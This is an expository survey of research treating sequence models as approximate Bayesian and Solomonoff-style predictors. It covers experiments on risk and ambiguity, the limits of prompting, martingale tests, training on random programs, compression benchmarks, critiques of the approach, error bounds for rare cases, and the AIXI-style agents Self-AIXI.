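Grau-Moya and colleagues gave trained agents a choice between ten white marbles and each of the 66 possible mixtures of ten red, white and green marbles. Agents trained with β = −1 mostly took the white marbles, and those trained with higher values of β were more willing to gamble. Agents trained with β = 0 were close to neutral. The pattern also held when agents had to learn the contents over 20 draws.

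Ambiguity needs a different method, because a single set of probabilities cannot explain how people respond to it. In the economist Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments, people avoid a box with an unknown mix of red and green both when green pays and when red pays. If they avoided it when green pays because they expected mostly red, they should want it when red pays. One explanation is that they consider several sets of probabilities and judge the box by the worst.

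Grau-Moya and colleagues used 20 agents, each trained separately on red, white and green marbles. These agents agreed about boxes containing only those colours and disagreed about anything new. Another agent made the decisions, seeing only the average and spread of the 20 value estimates. Its training also included blue marbles, which the 20 had never seen. The test introduced yellow marbles, which were new to every agent.

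The more yellow marbles a box held, the more the 20 agents disagreed. The deciding agent avoided boxes with yellow marbles if blue marbles had lost it points in training, and sought them out if blue marbles had gained it points. It had learned a general attitude to unfamiliar things from one example. In a larger test, agents moved around a room collecting marbles, and those with bad experiences of blue picked up fewer of the new grey ones. Their caution also led them to collect slightly fewer of the valuable green ones.

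These are toy problems. If all 20 agents make the same mistake about something new, they will agree, and the deciding agent will get no warning. The trainer also has to decide in advance whether the agent should expect unfamiliar things to turn out well or badly. It seems sensible for a robot working near people to expect a bad outcome, but an agent that explores to learn may need the opposite.

### What a prompt can and cannot do

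If a language model approximates a Bayesian predictor, a prompt works by changing the probabilities it assigns to possible tasks. Grau-Moya co-wrote two 2025 papers on the limits of this mechanism, one led by Genewein and the other by Li Kevin Wenliang. Genewein and colleagues summarise both in the 2026 review.

Prompting works when there is one target task and it had some probability in training. For example, if the predictor that treats every coin bias as equally likely is fed 70 heads and 30 tails, it will forecast heads with probability 71/102, or about 0.70, which prepares it for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In theory, enough of the right evidence can bring out any task the training data contained, however rare. This is useful to people who write prompts, but it also means the right prompt may bring out rare harmful behaviour in the data.

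A prompt cannot add a task that was missing from training. A predictor trained only on coins A and B will never give heads a probability above 75%, even for a coin that always lands heads.

Mixtures of tasks cause a less obvious failure. Suppose someone wants the predictor trained on all biases to behave as if the coin were either A or B, with equal chances. It should forecast 0.5 at first and 0.625 after one head. The predictor starts at 0.5 only if the prompt contains equal numbers of heads and tails. After one more head, it forecasts 0.667 if the prompt was empty, 0.6 if the prompt had one of each, and values ever closer to 0.5 for longer prompts. No prompt gives 0.625. Evidence normally narrows a Bayesian predictor's beliefs towards one answer, so a prompt cannot leave it undecided between exactly two. Fine-tuning can overcome this limit because it changes the weights, and with them the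 prior.

Even when a good prompt exists, it may be hard to find. Wenliang and colleagues found that, in some settings, the best prompts for an exact Bayesian predictor on simple binary data were unintuitive.

### Are language models Bayesian?

The strongest empirical challenge to this picture comes from a 2024 paper by Falck, Wang and Holmes. They tested language models on data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. For such data, a Bayesian predictor must satisfy the martingale property, which means that its current forecast equals the average forecast it expects to make after the next observation.

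The two-coin predictor's current forecast equals the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by the probability of each flip. After one head it forecasts 0.625, which another head would raise to 0.7 and a tail would lower to 0.5, and 0.625 × 0.7 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.625. If a predictor lacks this property, its own probabilities imply that its forecast will drift on average in a known direction, and a Bayesian would already have allowed for that. According to Genewein and colleagues, Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this property in leading language models.

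Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory describes only the optimum of training. They expect some deviation in real models, which have limited capacity and data and may not reach that optimum. This is a fair reading of the 2019 proof, whose assumptions were explicit. But it makes the theory hard to refute with a real model, since any failure can be attributed to distance from the optimum. To make testable predictions about language models, the theory would need a limit on how far they can be from the optimum, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a practical one.

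Another possible defence is that the martingale property applies only if the predictor should treat the order of the data as irrelevant, which may not be true of a model trained on human writing. People who invent coin flips tend to alternate too often, so the best predictor of written flips would predict tails after several heads. Such a predictor could be perfectly Bayesian about text and still fail a test designed for real coins. Settling this would require knowing the mixture of sources in the training text, which an analyst would also need to know to predict the model's behaviour from its data.

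## Universal prediction and its limits

Meta-training prepares a predictor only for the tasks it includes. Adding more tasks helps, and in theory training could include every task that a computer program can generate. Ray Solomonoff described the ideal predictor for that case in 1964. In 2024, Grau-Moya led an attempt to train ordinary neural networks to approximate it.

### Averaging over every program

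Solomonoff induction treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. A program is a string of zeros and ones, and a program p of length ℓ(p) starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), which is the chance of producing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The weight of an observed sequence x is a sum over all the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The probability of the next symbol is then M(x followed by that symbol) / M(x).

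Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101, and pretend that only two programs produce it. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 13-bit program prints 01 four times and then prints only 1s. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the predictor, applying Bayes' rule to programs as it was applied to coins earlier, gives a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89, that the next symbol is 0. If a 0 appears, it rules out the longer program.

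The scheme also covers random data. A short program can copy the rest of its input to its output. Reproducing n coin flips this way takes n bits beyond the program itself, so every sequence of n flips gets a weight proportional to 2^(−n), as it would from a fair coin.

If an N-bit program generates the data, a binary Solomonoff predictor will favour the wrong symbol at most N times. Each such mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and the true program always keeps its 2^(−N), so there is room for only N halvings. For a random source μ, Solomonoff proved a similar limit on the total expected squared error:

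Σ E[(M(next | past) − μ(next | past))²] ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

The sum runs over all time steps and all possible next symbols. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the source, is the length of the shortest program that generates it. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total error over an endless sequence is at most 693, which averages less than 0.0007 per symbol over the first million symbols. As *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out, this bound does not make every symbol predictable, because the source may be random.

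The bound also depends on the universal machine that runs the programs, which is in effect the choice of programming language. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, but Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a bad enough choice can make the error bounds arbitrarily large.

Nobody can compute M exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever without printing anything. No general method can determine whether a program that hasn't yet printed the next symbol ever will. Running more programs for longer accounts for more of the weight, but there is no way to tell how much is still missing.

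Such a predictor would cover every computable task, but it might still be hard to steer. Genewein and colleagues list as an open question whether a fairly short prompt could always prepare it for a chosen task.

### Training on random programs

M is impossible to compute but easy to sample from, by flipping a coin for each bit of a program, running the program and recording the output. The probability of drawing each program then equals its weight in the sum. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) combined this sampling method with the 2019 result that an ideal meta-trained network reproduces the mixture of its training tasks, which is Solomonoff's mixture if the tasks are random programs.

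In practice, anyone training a network this way has to limit the length, running time and output of the programs that generate its data. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that the training data approach Solomonoff's distribution as these limits rise. For the network's predictions to approach it too, the assumptions behind the 2019 proof must also hold, and the researchers call those assumptions unrealistic.

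Random programs are also rarely interesting. Only about one in 5,000 of those sampled produced anything other than a regular pattern. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that a trainer can favour some programs over others and still train towards a universal predictor, provided that every program keeps some chance of appearing and a few technical conditions hold. The new mixture is Solomonoff's sum for a different universal machine. A trainer can therefore favour programs that resemble human tasks, although the error bounds change with the machine. A sampler that imitated interesting programs raised their share from 0.02% to 2.5%, but the published results come from networks trained before this improvement.

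### What the networks learned

The programs were written in BrainPhoque, a variant of a deliberately tiny programming language. Its seven instructions move left or right along a row of 200 memory cells, raise or lower the number in the current cell, open or close a loop, and print. The numbers run from 0 to 16 and then wrap round to 0, which gives 17 symbols. Each program ran for 1,000 steps and could print up to 256 symbols.

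A program of five instructions can print the numbers from 1 to 16. It adds 1, opens a loop, prints, adds 1 and closes the loop. The loop ends when the cell wraps round to 0. If all seven instructions are equally likely, the probability that a random program starts this way is 1 in 7⁵, or 1 in 16,807.

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five architectures, each in three sizes: plain recurrent networks, LSTMs (recurrent networks with a more controllable internal memory), recurrent networks with an external stack, recurrent networks with an external tape, and Transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The largest Transformer had only six layers. They trained each network on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols and tested it on sequences of 256 and 1,024 symbols.

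One kind of data came from variable-order Markov sources, in which the number of past symbols that affect the next one depends on what those symbols are. After a 0, the next symbol might depend only on that 0, but after a 1 it might also depend on the symbol before. Context Tree Weighting is an exact Bayesian predictor for these sources. At sequence length 256, the largest Transformer matched it, with almost identical forecasts on individual sequences, and the largest LSTM came close.

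On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the Transformers' predictions deteriorated quickly after symbol 256, while the LSTMs predicted best. Genewein and colleagues suspect the Transformers' positional encodings, which mark each symbol's place in the sequence, because training never included positions beyond 256. The exact predictor works at any length, so a network can match it throughout the training range without having learned a rule that works beyond that range.

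The second kind of data came from 15 tasks in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), which Grau-Moya co-wrote. The tasks include reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks problems by the memory they need, from a fixed number of states, to a stack, to an unlimited tape. According to Grau-Moya and colleagues, the 2022 paper found that external memory helps networks predict better on such tasks. In their own experiments, where one network had to learn all 15 tasks at once, the largest Transformer clearly did best on sequences of length 256. Transformers again failed on longer sequences.

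The third kind of sequence, the output of random BrainPhoque programs, had no exact predictor to compare with, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper bound on Solomonoff's loss from the length of the program behind each sequence, after removing its useless instructions. For the counting program this would be 5 × log₂ 7, or about 14 bits. All the networks had a loss below the bound without seeing the programs, and larger networks did better. But the bound uses only one program for each sequence, while M sums over all of them, so the ideal loss could be much lower. The result therefore shows that the networks learned a good deal about program output, but it doesn't show that they came close to Solomonoff induction.

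The most direct test of universality was whether training on random programs helped with other data. On the 15 algorithmic tasks, the gain in accuracy was small and came from the Transformers. On the Markov data, LSTMs benefited most, measured against a weak baseline that guesses uniformly at random. The paper calls the transfer remarkable but says the results cannot guarantee that the networks share Solomonoff's universality.

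### Compression by language models

Training on text might produce a broader predictor than training on dull random programs. Any predictor can also serve as a compressor. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, stores a symbol to which the predictor assigns probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so lower log-loss means smaller files.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), which Grau-Moya also co-wrote, used this to test language models on data unlike their training text. Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla 70B, a model trained on text, compressed small image patches to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG. It compressed recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the model, which is about 140 times as large as the gigabyte of data it compressed. Much smaller Transformers trained on text made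 the image files bigger.

Genewein and colleagues draw on such results in their 2026 review, the programme's current statement. They argue that large sequence models are best understood as approximate Bayesian predictors that infer the process behind their data, and that these models may be among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far. They also say the gap between these models and Solomonoff induction remains large and will never close completely.

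Some of their evidence comes from chess. A Transformer with 270 million parameters, trained to imitate a strong chess engine's position scores on 10 million games, reached a tournament rating of 2,299 without searching ahead. It also solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles it had not seen. Memorised positions cannot explain these results. But the engine supplied the right answers during training, so the network learned to approximate a known program rather than discover it from raw data.

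### Statistics or programs?

Wan and Mei (2025) make the connection with Solomonoff more directly. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* presents a theorem that the next-word probabilities of a sufficiently trained language model approximate Solomonoff's. Young objects that such comparisons leave out training, since a language model first learns from a large collection of separate texts, whereas Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence. Young's alternative averages over universal machines and updates the weight given to each machine using a whole dataset.

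Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, makes a more basic objection. Log-loss rewards a model for matching its training data and does not weight programs by their length, so a low loss is no evidence that the model approximates Solomonoff induction. According to Zenil, Wan and Mei's argument must also assume that the programs they build from a language model carry most of the weight in Solomonoff's sum.

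Zenil accepts that a network could learn a Solomonoff-like procedure, but cites Grau-Moya's experiments to show that the structure would come from the training data. The networks in those experiments had an ordinary loss, and the program generator supplied the structure. In the DeepMind theory, the structure also comes from the training data. The disagreement is over how closely human text resembles a mixture of the outputs of all programs. Genewein and colleagues call varied text approximately universal, but concede that it does not cover the output of every program.

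Zenil also considers compression a weak test, because ordinary compressors save space by exploiting repetition and uneven frequencies. Such a compressor treats the digits of π as random, although a short program can generate them all. The image and speech results are open to this objection, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other, as do neighbouring sound samples. The results show that a text model can pick up unfamiliar regularities from its context, but those regularities may be purely statistical. The match with Context Tree Weighting doesn't answer this objection either, because that predictor covers only Markov sources.

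Zenil's own experiments are less decisive than the argument. In one, predictors saw 16 bits from a simple rule and had to continue the sequence for 64 more. A small Transformer was right 54% of the time, and a search through candidate programs that favoured shorter ones was right 65% of the time. Giving all the matching candidates equal weight raised this to 75%, so the search's advantage came from having the right candidates rather than from preferring short ones. The experiment also does not test meta-learning, because the Transformer had trained only on those 16 bits and had no earlier tasks to learn from.

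The other experiment tested 26 versions of real language models on strings made from three digits. Zenil compared them with a predictor that only counts how often each symbol has appeared. A Bayesian mixture that gives this counter 10% of its weight can never fall more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits behind it. On their worst strings of 24 symbols, the language models fell between 4.5 and 128 bits behind, with a median of 36.5.

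This rules out one particular mixture. Solomonoff's predictor might give the counter far less than 10% of its weight, and its guarantee would then allow a larger shortfall. A shortfall that kept growing forever would be stronger evidence. Zenil followed six models for 256 symbols, and the shortfall stopped growing in three of them, but that is too few symbols to tell what happens in the long run. The measurements also ignored any probability the models gave to outputs other than the three digits, which was up to 83% in one case.

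On this evidence, Zenil is right that neither low loss nor good compression shows that a model performs Solomonoff induction, but the stronger claim that language models only compress statistically remains unproven. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) suggests a useful next step, which is to score a network meta-trained to approximate the universal predictor against an exact Bayesian reference over programs.

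### Small average errors and rare situations

Nobody has a practical upper bound on how far a trained network is from the ideal, but *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) works out how much harm even a small gap can cause.

In an environment that has weight w in the training mixture, the ideal predictor's total squared error is of order log₂(1/w). If a network's log-loss over a whole sequence is within η bits of the ideal, averaged over the mixture, the network can have an additional error of order η/w in that environment. Li and Teng proved that no better general guarantee is possible.

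If w = 2^(−20), about one training sequence in a million comes from this environment. Ignoring constants, the ideal predictor's error in this environment is 20. With η = 0.001, the additional error can reach 0.001 × 2²⁰, or about 1,000, but its average over all environments, weighted by their frequency in training, is only about 0.001.

Their proof shows how both can be true. Suppose one training sequence in a million begins with a particular opening, after which the network gives fifty-fifty odds for each of the next 1,000 symbols. This adds at most 1,000 bits of loss to each such sequence, but they are so rare that the average loss rises by at most about 0.001 bits. In an environment that always begins with that opening, the network gives those fifty-fifty odds every time.

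Li and Teng draw no conclusion about safety, but their work seems to imply that an excellent average score cannot show that a system will behave sensibly in situations that were very rare in training. Some of the most dangerous situations are of this kind, and they may be more common in use, especially if somebody writes a prompt to bring them about. This weakens one attraction of the group's approach, the hope that a proof about ideal training would cover cases nobody had tested, because a network can be very close to the ideal on average and still lose almost all of that protection in a rare case.

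The theorem describes the worst predictor that meets the condition, and does not show that trained networks fail this way. A network that shares what it learns between similar situations might do much better. Li and Teng also show that moderately rare tasks are much safer. If a trainer raises the share of an important family of tasks to 1%, the η/w term falls to 0.1 for the same η. The trainer could also train against the worst result in any category of task instead of the overall average. Both remedies require the trainer to know beforehand which rare situations matter.

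### Predictors that must act

Accurate prediction would still not be enough for an agent. Solomonoff induction is passive, and a system that acts on its predictions can fall into self-delusion. Genewein and colleagues describe a further problem they call a gap between knowing and doing. In the LMAct benchmark, leading language models of the time could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly but often played it badly. Showing them more expert games often made no difference or made their play worse. Self-delusion is an unlikely explanation, since both players can see the whole board. Those models are now well behind the best agents, so the result matters mainly as evidence that a model can have knowledge without acting on it.

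Genewein and colleagues draw their theory of action from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which combines Solomonoff induction with an exhaustive search through possible plans. A variant called Self-AIXI replaces most of the search with prediction of its own behaviour. It estimates how well each available action would turn out if it then behaved as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the best estimate and learns from that choice, so its predictions of itself gradually come to reflect its improved behaviour.

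The agent learns from its own actions without self-delusion because it keeps its beliefs about its future behaviour separate from its beliefs about the world. It updates the first from its choices and the second from how the world responds. Elliot Catt and colleagues proved that the agent's expected performance approaches AIXI's as its experience grows without limit. The proof concerns ideal mixtures that nobody can compute in full, and the agent can still make serious mistakes before its performance converges.
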